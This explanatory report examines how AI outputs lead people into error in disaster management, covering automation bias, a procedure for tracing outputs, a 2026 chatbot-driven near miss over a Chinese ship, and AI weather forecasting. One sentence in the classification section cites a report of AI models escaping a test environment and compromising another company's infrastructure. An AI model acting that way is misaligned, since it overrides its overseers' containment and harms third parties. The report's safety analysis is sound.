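# How AI can contribute to disasters through human error and through its use in disaster management

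## What it means for AI to contribute to a disaster indirectly

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in much of disaster management, from forecasting floods to deciding where relief supplies go. It can help cause a disaster, or make one worse, without controlling anything. For example, after two days of rain, a flood model might underestimate a river's coming peak by a metre and place it just below the top of the embankment. The forecast is too low to trigger an alarm, and the duty officer, who has thirty other rivers to watch, does not call anyone at the gauge. Nobody orders an evacuation, and the river floods the streets at night while people are asleep.

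AI contributes to a disaster indirectly when its output makes harm more likely or worse, but only through what people or institutions then do or fail to do. For example, a flood model's error can do harm because an officer assumes that no warning means no danger, and a town relies on the officer. An older river model or a human forecaster could have produced the same wrong figure, so any judgment of the AI's role requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

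### Disasters, hazards and the work of managing them

A United Nations expert working group set out the standard vocabulary in a 2016 report. It defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society" that arises when a hazardous event strikes exposed and vulnerable people and property. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that can cause harm, such as a flood, an earthquake or a chemical release. Exposure means the presence of people, houses and infrastructure where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to harm. In a flood, for example, care home residents may be vulnerable because they cannot manage stairs. The group also defines capacity as the strengths and resources a community uses to cope, such as buses, sirens and people who know the evacuation plan.

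These terms help show how a bad forecast does harm. When a forecast underestimates a flood, residents lose hours in which they could have left. More of them are still exposed when the water arrives, and the buses and sirens go unused, even though the flood itself is no larger. The definition also excludes emergencies that do not seriously disrupt a community. One ambulance sent to the wrong street is therefore not a disaster, although the same fault repeated across a city after an earthquake could well be part of one.

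Disaster management runs from forecast to warning, emergency call, dispatch, damage assessment and aid, and AI has uses at every stage. Forecasting models estimate how high a river will rise. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025) also lists estimating the size of a tsunami before it arrives. At the warning stage, software compares the forecast with a threshold and can draft the message to the public. On emergency lines, it can transcribe calls and suggest which are urgent. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes models that also sort social media posts, separating calls for help and reports of damage from other posts. For dispatch, software can recommend which crew to send and by what route. Image models compare satellite or drone pictures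 from before and after the disaster and mark the buildings that look damaged. Other models then estimate repair costs and needs, and agencies can use those estimates to divide up money and supplies.

Each stage feeds the next, so an early mistake can affect later stages. The United Nations group divides early warning systems into knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. It says that a failure in one component, or poor coordination between them, can make the whole system fail. Such failures can happen without AI. Dcruz and colleagues write that during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, federal, state and local authorities coordinated so poorly that aid and evacuation came late.

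### A classification of disasters by cause

Pouresmaeil and colleagues sort disasters by cause into four types: natural, human-caused, technological and AI-caused. They then combine these into hybrids. The table gives the four types and the three pairings that involve AI, with examples from their scheme.

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Natural | Earthquakes, floods, wildfires |
| Human-caused | Chernobyl (1986), the Rana Plaza factory collapse (2013), the Beirut port explosion (2020) |
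| Technological | The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger (1986), the blackout in northeastern North America (2003) |
| AI-caused | No disaster so far; incidents such as the death of a pedestrian under an Uber self-driving car (2018) |
| Natural and AI-caused | Hypothetical: a biased or badly calibrated system misdirects the response to a natural disaster |
| Human-caused and AI-caused | Hypothetical: software that monitors social media produces misleading information and the public panics |
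| Technological and AI-caused | Hypothetical: a system that controls a power plant malfunctions |

They call AI acting alone a "primarily hypothetical" cause of disaster, because it lacks the complexity and the capacity for autonomous decisions needed to cause one. They add that AI may still contribute indirectly or facilitate human error, and that building it into disaster management creates hazards of its own. Their reason now holds up less well than their conclusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure, a serious incident but nowhere near a disaster.

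The scheme is useful mainly as a reminder that several causes can combine to produce a disaster. It provides little evidence about AI, since every disaster in its AI categories is imaginary and the real cases are incidents that Pouresmaeil and colleagues do not call disasters. In one of these incidents, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016, which has little to do with disasters such as floods or fires.

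The categories also overlap, as Pouresmaeil and colleagues admit. A cyberattack, for example, may count as technological or human-caused depending on the context. It is also hard to see why they put the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill among disasters with a partly natural cause, since their own description mentions only an explosion on the rig, human error and poor safety practices. Four causes allow fifteen combinations, but the scheme has fourteen. It omits the combination of human, technological and AI causes without a natural hazard, which is where a chemical leak that spread because operators trusted a faulty AI detector would belong.

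A more serious problem for studying indirect contributions is that the scheme lists a disaster's causes but not their order. The flooded town belongs under "natural, human-caused and AI-caused", but so would a town where the AI forecast was wrong, the officer ignored it, and the evacuation failed because someone had locked the bus depot. The AI error led to the human error only in the first town; in the second, the two errors were unrelated, so fixing the model would not have saved anyone.

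The examples that Pouresmaeil and colleagues give after mentioning indirect contribution do not clarify what counts as indirect either. They are cybersecurity breaches, crashes of autonomous vehicles, malfunctioning robots and discriminatory decisions. A vehicle that steers itself into a pedestrian causes the harm directly. A cyberattack has a deliberate attacker, and the AI may be the weapon or the target, but it need not mislead anyone in either role. Only the discriminatory decisions resemble the flood case, and only if a person reads the output and acts on it.

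### Direct and indirect contribution

Suppose an AI system controls a dam's spillway gates, misjudges the inflow and opens them, flooding a village downstream. Its contribution is direct because no person acts between the system's output and the flood. If the system makes the same error but only recommends a gate setting, and an operator then opens the gates, the village still floods. The AI's contribution is now indirect because the operator could have checked the reservoir gauge and left the gates shut.

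Keeping the operator allows for human review, meaning a person's check of an AI output before anyone acts on it. How much the operator can check depends on the time and information available. An operator with twenty seconds and no other instrument can do little except press the button, which makes the AI's contribution effectively direct. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems work together, states that a reviewer who defers to a flawed system may amplify its error instead of stopping it.

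Official definitions of AI incidents cover both kinds of case. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the reporting of serious incidents under the European Union's AI law, treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The cause may be indirect, and one of the draft's examples is a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. As with the doctor, whether the AI contributed to the flood officer's mistake depends on what would have happened without it. The AI contributed to the disaster if the river gauges showed the danger plainly and the officer would have read them before the AI was introduced, but its error made no difference to the town if the old model would have given the same harmless-looking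 peak.

There is less agreement on how much human misuse to include. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, counts harm from uses outside a system's intended purpose. The Commission's draft covers only misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, so it leaves out users' unexpected errors. An agency's use of a river model on a coastal storm surge might therefore count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition but not under the Commission's. Who would be legally responsible is a separate question.

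### How people go wrong with machines

Most indirect contributions occur through a few kinds of human error that researchers know well from cockpits and hospitals. The best known is automation bias, in which people favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two explanations: people overlook the cues that would reveal an error, or they believe the system's judgement is better than theirs. It also notes that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found the bias with ordinary automation as well.

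Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the officer evacuates the northern valley because the model shows the flood there, although callers in the southern valley report water in their homes. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as in the river town. One wrong map can cause both on the same night if the officer sends buses north and nobody warns people in the south. The omission is usually harder to notice at the time, because the screen looks the same as it would on a night without a flood and shows no advice for a colleague to question.

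Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Psychologists treat it as a matter of attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which is about AI systems that leave safety-critical findings out of their reports, draws on research in which people gave less attention to the channels that a machine was handling. It predicts that people will not challenge a trusted system's omissions. Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice, but a complacent flood officer never opens the gauge reading, while one with automation bias opens it, sees that the river is higher than the model allows, and decides that the gauge must be faulty.

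Better models may not solve this problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how military cadets and the general public use AI advice, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The study interprets this as a sign that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The comparison does not quite show that, because the better aid was both more accurate and more consistent, and occasional failures may keep users alert. Either way, a better model gives a flood service fewer errors, but each remaining error is more likely to go unchecked. The total harm may still fall, and often will, but by less than the model's improvement suggests.

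People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. Researchers call this disuse, or algorithm aversion when people keep distrusting the machine despite good evidence that it works. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes people who prefer their own intuition even after seeing an algorithm outperform them. It considers over-reliance more dangerous in many cases, but that ranking is doubtful for disasters. An officer who dismisses a correct flood alarm leaves the town just as unprepared as one who trusts a system that failed to raise an alarm.

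Human judgement is not always safer than an automated system's. Dcruz and colleagues tested an automated system against people who had experienced disasters as victims, volunteers or stakeholders, on tasks such as judging how useful a report was and how severe the damage looked. The system's accuracy was 38.93% higher. The test used archived tweets and images, some with unreliable labels, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare in a live emergency. It is still a reason not to assume that departing from a machine's advice is always prudent.

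Disuse is often understandable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how much AI models rely on software tools, repeats a long-standing finding from research on people that false alarms, or warnings with no event, are a common cause of disuse. An officer who has evacuated the same valley three times in one spring for floods that never came will be somewhat weary of a fourth alarm, and so will the residents.

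A missed event is an event with no warning, or with one that is too weak or too late. A siren that sounds after the road out has flooded still counts as a miss. With the same forecasts, an agency can miss fewer events by warning on weaker evidence, but it will raise more false alarms. Waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. People also learn to disregard a system after repeated false alarms, and to stop checking it after a long run of correct forecasts.

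People can still prevent harm when a model misses a flood. If a farmer calls to say that the river has reached the lower field, and the officer trusts the farmer's report over the model's output and gets people out, the outcome is a near miss, meaning a chain of errors that someone stopped before it caused serious harm. The OECD classes near misses as "AI hazards", a different sense of "hazard" from the one that describes the river. Near misses are easy to overlook because nobody drowns and the model's error may be recorded only as a line in the night's log.

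## Tracing how an AI output can lead people into error, and deciding where to use AI

An agency can look for indirect contributions before a system goes live, when they are still easy to prevent. A small team takes each planned output, such as a forecast, a map or a draft message, and traces on paper how it will reach the people who will act on it. Developers cannot do this alone, because most of the knowledge they would need is about the agency's shifts, phone lines and habits. The team should therefore include a duty officer and someone who receives the officer's instructions, such as the manager of a bus depot.

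### Five questions about each output

The team writes down who reads each output, what they do next, how much time they have, what independent evidence they hold and who can stop the action. The table shows the answers for three outputs of an imaginary flood service.

| Output | Reader | Next action | Time to decide | Independent evidence | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the river will overtop the embankment | Duty officer | Orders an evacuation | Three hours | River gauge, calls from residents | The officer; once the buses have left, the depot manager |
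| No alarm | Duty officer | Turns to another river | Three hours, but nobody is counting | The same gauge and calls, if the officer looks | Nobody, because there is no action to stop |
| Summary of the night's field reports, written by a language model | Head of the morning shift | Moves crews between towns | Twenty minutes | The original field reports | Crew leaders |

"No alarm" needs its own row, because errors of omission start there.

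The list of readers should include people the designers never had in mind. If the officer sends the mayor a screenshot of the flood map, the mayor may read it without the legend that explains the colours.

An officer usually has less time to check a flood forecast than the hours left before the peak, because evacuation takes up some of them. If a forecast arrives at 6 pm, the river will peak at 2 am and an evacuation takes five hours, the officer has to decide by 9 pm. Phoning someone near a river and comparing the answer with the model takes ten minutes, so the officer can check at most eighteen of the thirty rivers in that time, even if the manual requires checking them all. The agency could add a second officer, or tell the first to start with the rivers that the model puts closest to overtopping. But a river whose peak the model badly underestimates would go to the bottom of that list.

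Evidence is independent of an AI output only if no single fault could make both wrong. Two dashboards that display the same model's forecast give the officer one piece of evidence. A river gauge is not fully independent if the model uses its readings, because a forecast corrupted by a stuck gauge will match what the gauge shows. A report from a farmer standing in the lower field is independent of both the gauge and the model.

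The person responsible for stopping the action needs the authority to stop it, a way to learn of the error, and a working means of contacting whoever is carrying out the order. Agencies often name someone in this box on the form who lacks at least one of these.

### Five routes to harm

After writing down the answers, the team tests whether each output could lead to harm in any of five ways. The team can run most of these tests during an ordinary training exercise.

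A wrong output can do harm because people believe it. To test for this, the team slips a false forecast into an exercise and records how many officers query it and how long they take. The error has to be plausible, such as a peak a metre too low. Reviewers can miss errors even when reviewing is their whole job, so a manager's confidence in the staff can't replace these measurements. Showing a confidence score beside the forecast may not help much. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, warns that AI models tend to be overconfident when conditions drift away from their training data, which is when officers most need to know that a forecast may be wrong.

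People can also assume that no alarm means no danger. An alarm may be absent because the model ran and found no danger, because it has not run since noon, or because it does not cover that river. The team can disconnect the data feed during an exercise and time how long people take to notice. If nobody notices, the screen needs to show when the model last ran and which rivers it does not cover.

Sometimes the output is correct and people misread or ignore it. A duty officer might take a 30% chance of flooding as "probably fine", or read a height above sea level as a height above the riverbed. Accuracy tests won't detect this problem because the model has made no error. A better test is to show the output, without coaching, to the people who would receive it and ask what they would do.

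When people rewrite an AI output, they can drop its source and its uncertainty. Suppose an image model marks a bridge as possibly damaged, with low confidence, from one cloudy picture. Someone writes in a summary that the bridge is damaged, the writer of the morning briefing reports it closed, and a local news site repeats the briefing. A second AI system then retrieves the news story and presents it as confirmation. The team can test for this by tracing ten statements from the final briefing of an exercise back to a gauge, a picture or a caller. If any can't be traced, the agency can require writers to put the source and the uncertainty in the same sentence as the claim, because people copying text tend to leave out separate notes.

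Finally, a correction may not reach people who are already acting. Police in the United States confronted a school pupil in 2025 over an AI gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled. Corrections often take longer to arrive than orders, because by then the bus drivers have left the depot and the officer has moved on. If an order reaches every driver in ten minutes but its withdrawal takes forty, some drivers will keep following the cancelled order for more than half an hour. The team can measure both times in an exercise, counting the withdrawal as complete only when the last driver confirms it.

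### The near miss over a Chinese ship

A case from 2026 shows how several of these routes can combine. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The United Nations definition of hazards excludes armed conflict, so a war at sea would not be a disaster in the usual sense here, but a false damage report could move through a relief agency by the same steps.

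In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The military began preparing to intercept the ship, sent up aircraft and got armed personnel ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the error and called off the operation.

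The table marks where someone could have checked. The middle column is inference from the reported sequence.

| Step | Possible check | What CNN's sources reported |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst finds the line in the manifest or the intercept that supports it | The analyst went on to write up the finding |
| AI turns the finding into a report | The analyst states in the text that a chatbot identified the cargo | The familiar format apparently made the report look like a conventional one |
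| The report circulates | A second analyst confirms the cargo from the original material | The military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information |
| Forces prepare and aircraft take off | A commander makes take-off conditional on that confirmation | Preparations went ahead |
| Personnel get ready to board | Officials reread the underlying intelligence | They did so, found the error and stopped the operation |

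The analyst believed a wrong output, and the rewriting hid its source. A commander who received the report had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved, because the report looked like the ones commanders act on every day. This was a near miss because the correction reached the people preparing to board.

The reason the officials looked again matters a good deal. If a rule requires them to reread the evidence before every boarding, the last check worked as intended, although very late. If they looked again only because one of them happened to be suspicious, a similar error may not be caught next time. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision, which is a fair criticism of anyone who treats human presence as a safeguard in itself. People took part at every stage, but nobody caught the error until some of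 them went back to the evidence.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations to board. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, US Central Command did not immediately respond either. Schuler, AFP and Biddle all draw on CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The case is good enough to suggest checks, but it does not show how often such errors happen.

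It also does not show that AI made this kind of mistake more likely. In 1993 the United States, with no chatbot involved, accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. To judge whether AI made the 2026 mistake more likely, we would need to know whether an analyst working by hand would have drawn the same conclusion from the same manifest. The AI may have made its biggest difference afterwards, by making it quick to turn an unconfirmed finding into a polished report.

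### Three accounts of how accidents happen

The tracing procedure follows one output at a time. Three older accident theories help a team see what it might miss by working this way, and each would direct attention to a different part of the ship case.

The British psychologist James Reason described an organisation's safeguards as layers of defence, each with holes in it. In this "Swiss cheese model", an accident happens when the holes line up and an error passes through every layer. Reason also distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by people doing the work directly, from latent conditions, which managers and designers create long before an accident. The analyst's trust in the chatbot was an active failure. A report template with no space to explain how the author reached a finding would be a latent condition, as would a rota that makes one officer responsible for thirty rivers.

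The model is useful for counting checks if they are independent. Suppose three people check a forecast and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, an error gets past all three about once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If two of them read only a summary of the first person's conclusion, they will miss whatever that person missed, and one error in ten will get past all three. AI makes this dependence easier to overlook because a single system can supply the forecast, the summary and the briefing in different formats.

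The American sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about adding layers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another with little slack and a small failure spreads before anyone can step in. Safety devices can increase the risk by adding more parts that interact. An agency that installs a second AI system to check the first should consider this risk, especially if staff cannot tell which system is wrong when the two disagree.

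The main objection to Perrow is that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They attributed the good safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. If they are right, accidents in such systems are not inevitable. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) supported Perrow by documenting a string of close calls in the American nuclear forces, which had an apparently excellent record. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because Perrow gave no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, and almost any system can look complex after an accident.

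An agency can use the idea of coupling without settling that question, simply by adding slack. A cargo ship is slow, so it would rarely escape during an hour spent confirming its cargo. A flood service has less time, but it can move buses to the edge of town while an officer checks the gauge by phone, and bring them back with little lost if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In this view, accidents happen when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing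 who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each order could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause this.

An evacuation order can be unsafe in all four of the ways that STPA lists. The officer may fail to give it when a flood is coming, give it when the only road out is already under water, give it too early or too late, or lift it too soon, while the river is still rising. For each case, the team asks what the officer would have to believe for the decision to seem reasonable, and how an AI output could create that belief. The officer might lift the order too soon because the model's forecast shows the first of two flood peaks passing but ends before the second.

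For the ship, an investigator using STPA would start from the order to board and ask what the commander needed to know before giving it. The commander needed to know the source of the identification, among other things, but the control structure had no dependable way to provide that information. An investigator looking only for broken parts might have missed this, since everyone after the first analyst could have followed their usual procedure. STPA takes time and some training, and it does not produce probabilities, but a small agency can still work through the four questions about orders in an afternoon.

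### Which tasks suit AI

Tracing shows how an output could do harm, but an agency also needs to know whether AI is good at the task. The SAPEA review is the broadest recent attempt to answer this. Its working group compared what people, conventional machines and AI each do better, a method that dates back to lists Paul Fitts published in 1951.

The group concludes that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. These tasks include environmental monitoring, early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and sorting social media posts. In each, the system looks for familiar patterns in more material than people could read in the time available. For several of them, people can later compare the output with what happened, for example by checking whether a river rose to four metres as forecast.

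Other tasks have no such answer to compare with. SAPEA describes a comparison of two ways of rating the vulnerability of communes in Burkina Faso. One used INFORM, an index whose designers chose its indicators from theory. The other used a statistical method that derives the important patterns from the data. Both used the same datasets, yet the statistical method ranked many of INFORM's most vulnerable communes as least vulnerable, and vice versa. Neither ranking is obviously the true one. An agency that uses either to direct aid is choosing a definition of vulnerability, and may not notice that it is doing so.

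SAPEA lists four areas where agencies should use something other than AI. The first is moral decisions that trade some people's interests against others', such as which of two towns gets the only helicopter. The second is work that depends on local knowledge that no dataset contains. The third is unprecedented crises, because there is nothing similar to train AI on. The fourth is building trust with residents or between governments.

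These limits rest on different kinds of reasons. SAPEA says that reframing a problem when the first approach fails is beyond AI's capabilities, but also notes that models are getting better at extreme weather they have not seen before. It was judging the systems of 2025, and models have improved quickly since, so an agency should test this limit on current ones. The objection to handing over moral decisions is more durable, because much of it doesn't depend on ability. SAPEA doubts that AI has any mandate to make such decisions, and a more capable model would not have one either, whereas residents can question a mayor about the helicopter and vote the mayor out.

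AI works best on frequent hazards, but the worst losses may come from an event unlike any on record. A flood service could use an AI model successfully for ten ordinary winters, let its other forecasting skills lapse, and then depend on the model in a winter for which the model has no useful training data. SAPEA recommends combining AI with other forecasting methods, because conventional models often extrapolate better to conditions outside the historical record. This only helps if someone still knows how to run the conventional models and interpret their results.

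The review has limits. A small group wrote it in under six months, and it does not rate individual products because a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another. It also found no evidence on how much human control is adequate for different uses in crisis management. Its advice can help an agency narrow down which tasks to use AI for, but the agency still has to test a flood forecasting system on its own rivers.

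### The case for adoption and the case for restraint

Supporters of adoption point out that emergency services are already stretched. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, describe pervasive staffing problems and shrinking funds in a profession that must make urgent decisions under uncertainty. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) adds that hazards are becoming more frequent and intense, and that the demands on emergency managers often exceed their capacity. The realistic alternative to an AI forecast may therefore be a forecast by a tired officer monitoring thirty rivers, so it would be misleading to compare the AI with a careful expert who has all night.

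Speed is another reason to use AI. After an earthquake, image models can analyze satellite and drone pictures of a whole region in near real time, while crews are deciding where to dig. A rough map in the first hour may save more people than an accurate one two days later, as long as the crews know it is rough.

The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) emphasizes using AI for some administrative work, so that staff have more time for work that only people can do while remaining part of each decision. RAND wrote its study for the same foundation's programme, so the two should not count as separate endorsements.

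How much time an agency saves by using AI depends on how long it takes to check the output. Suppose a service writes forty situation reports a night at fifteen minutes each, or ten hours in all. If AI drafts them and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes three hours and twenty minutes, and the service saves more than six and a half hours. If proper checking means going back to the original messages, at twelve minutes a report, the service saves only two hours. The larger saving will look better in a business case, but in the ship example, someone had to go back to the original material to find the error.

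The best argument for adopting AI is that people and models tend to make different mistakes, so together they can notice more than either would alone. For example, the model can monitor every river through the night, and the officer knows that the gauge at the old mill sticks in cold weather. SAPEA favours designs that let people see what the system is doing and redirect it. It also cites research in which more automation made performance worse, because people lost track of the situation and coordinated badly. Having a person at the screen is not enough, so joint work has to be designed and practised.

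Critics of AI doubt that companies describe their products honestly to buyers. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, accuses technology leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She also accuses them of lobbying to regulate themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. If she is right, both practices could make AI more likely to contribute to disasters indirectly, through human error. An officer who has heard for years that an AI system is smarter than any person will find it harder to overrule, and a company that escapes liability has less reason to warn customers where its product fails.

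Bender (2026), a linguist who has long studied the social effects of language technology, goes further, calling the middle ground on AI "untenable" in an August social media post and urging firm resistance. Bender's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, gives an example from Seattle, citing the Seattle Times. For two years the city had used software from the Danish company Corti to advise dispatchers whether a call needed a rapid response or could go to a nurse line. The fire department confirmed that it had introduced the system without public review and without telling callers. The newsletter's complaint about secrecy is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether callers came to harm or fared better than they would have with dispatchers alone. The secrecy also made that question harder for outsiders to examine.

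The two sides disagree partly about whether an agency that adopts AI for a limited use can keep it limited. Bender's doubts have some support. In the ship case, an analyst's query became the basis of a military operation within a few steps, and CNN reported that different parts of the military use different AI systems under different safety procedures. But an agency that refuses AI altogether still has one officer for thirty rivers. Gebru's criticism of marketing is a good reason to distrust a sales presentation, but it has little bearing on a river model that the agency has tested against ten years of its own floods. It applies more strongly to general-purpose chatbots, which will answer almost any question whether or not anyone has tested them on it.

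Cost is another reason against adoption, and one that supporters mention less. Foubert and colleagues describe commercial products as extremely costly. For a poor county, the fair comparison may be between buying a subscription and hiring another night-shift officer who could also answer the phone.

### Using AI, restricting it or keeping it out

It is easier to decide where to use AI by judging each output separately than by judging a whole system. A flood service might accept a model's forecasts, restrict the use of its summaries, and reject its ranking of which towns to rescue first, even if all three come from the same supplier.

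An agency has good grounds to use an AI output when it beats the current method in tests on local cases, and when the people reading it have the evidence to notice a serious error in time. The comparison has to include the current method's failures. If the current forecast misses four floods in twenty and the new one misses two, the new one is probably worth having, unless the two it misses are the large ones or it raises far more false alarms.

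An AI output can sometimes be worth using even when nobody checks it. On a remote river with no gauge and nobody to phone, an unchecked forecast may still be better than none. The agency should then say openly that nobody checks the forecast, and respond to it only in ways that are easy to reverse.

Restricting the use of AI makes sense when its output is useful but could still lead people into error by one of the five routes. The agency can limit the system to rivers where it has tested it, or let it raise alarms but never cancel one that a person has raised. It can also allow AI to draft reports if a named person confirms each factual claim against the original material. This last rule would probably have stopped the ship report before it circulated. Each restriction has drawbacks. For example, a system that can only add alarms will produce more false ones, and confirming claims against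 the original material takes up some of the time that the drafting saved.

SAPEA distinguishes three levels of human control over an AI system. With a person in the loop, the system takes no action until someone approves it. With a person on the loop, the system acts within set limits while someone watches and can intervene. With people out of the loop, it runs without routine supervision, though they can usually still switch it off. SAPEA reads the European Union's AI Act as ruling out this last level for high-risk uses, which include dispatching emergency services and sorting emergency calls. General early-warning tools mostly fall outside that category. Approval is a weak safeguard if the person cannot understand or question the advice, so an agency should work out how much time and evidence that person will have before choosing a level.

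An agency should not use AI where an error would be serious and hard to reverse, nobody could catch it in time, and tests do not show that AI does better than the people or systems already in place. It should also not let AI make decisions that someone must justify to the people who lose out. In a flood, for example, a model can estimate how many people are stranded on roofs in each town, but the person who sends the only helicopter to one town should be able to give reasons beyond the model's recommendation.

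These decisions can go out of date when a supplier updates the model, a new template omits the line that names the source, or the depot manager who could recall the buses retires. Any of these changes can make an error possible again after the team had prevented it, so the agency needs to repeat the tracing after each such change, even if the change doesn't involve AI.

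## Checking AI forecasts of extreme events

The forecast is usually the first output to trace, because an error in it can affect every later stage. On most standard measures, AI models now forecast ordinary weather better than the physics-based models that forecasters have relied on for decades, and they take much less computing power to run. But disasters tend to come from extreme weather, and researchers still disagree about how well AI forecasts it.

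### How an AI weather model works

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to predict conditions in each box a few minutes later, then repeats this step until the forecast reaches next week. A leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs on a supercomputer.

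Most AI models don't use these equations. During training, a neural network takes in the state of the atmosphere at a past moment and predicts the state a few hours later, often six. The training program compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across about forty years of weather. Most models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models find patterns in these records too subtle for a person to extract.

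To make a forecast, the network starts from today's weather, predicts six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as the next starting point. Forty rounds give a ten-day forecast, and any error in an early round carries over into later ones. According to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, AI models run ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as fast as the best physics-based ones.

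Most AI weather models still take their estimate of current weather from a physics-based system, so an error in that estimate can spoil both the AI forecast and the physics-based one. The AI model may also need retraining when the physics-based system changes. ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, and its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes how further training on data from the new version improved its AI model's forecasts.

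### Why some models blur extremes

Developers often measure a forecast's error by its average squared error. Suppose a hurricane has a one in five chance of striking a port with winds of 50 metres per second, and the wind there will be 10 metres per second if it misses. The single forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the two outcomes, 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 metres per second. This is a gale, which will not occur in either case. A harbour master who closes the port only when the forecast reaches 25 metres per second would leave it open, despite the one in five chance of a hurricane.

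An ensemble avoids this by producing many forecasts, called members. If there are fifty, about ten should show the hurricane hitting the port, and the harbour master can see a 20% chance of disaster. Developers can train such a model with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the whole set of forecasts against what happened. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves, and a lower score is better. An ensemble with a fifth of its members showing a hit scores 32 − 6.4 = 25.6 if the hurricane strikes and 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 if it misses. With a 20% chance of a strike, the average score is 6.4.

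| Forecast for the port | Average squared error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 320 | 8.0 |
| 18 metres per second | 256 | 12.8 |
| 50 metres per second | 1,280 | 32.0 |
| 20% chance of 50, 80% chance of 10 | 256 (for its mean, 18) | 6.4 |

Squared error therefore rewards a forecast of 18, while the CRPS rewards giving both possibilities with the right odds. ECMWF runs AI models trained with each kind of score. *AIFS Single* produces one forecast and is trained with squared error, which *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) links to smoother forecasts at longer lead times. *AIFS ENS* produces 51 forecasts and is trained with a version of the CRPS. Google DeepMind's GenCast instead uses diffusion, in which the model turns random noise step by step into a possible state of the weather.

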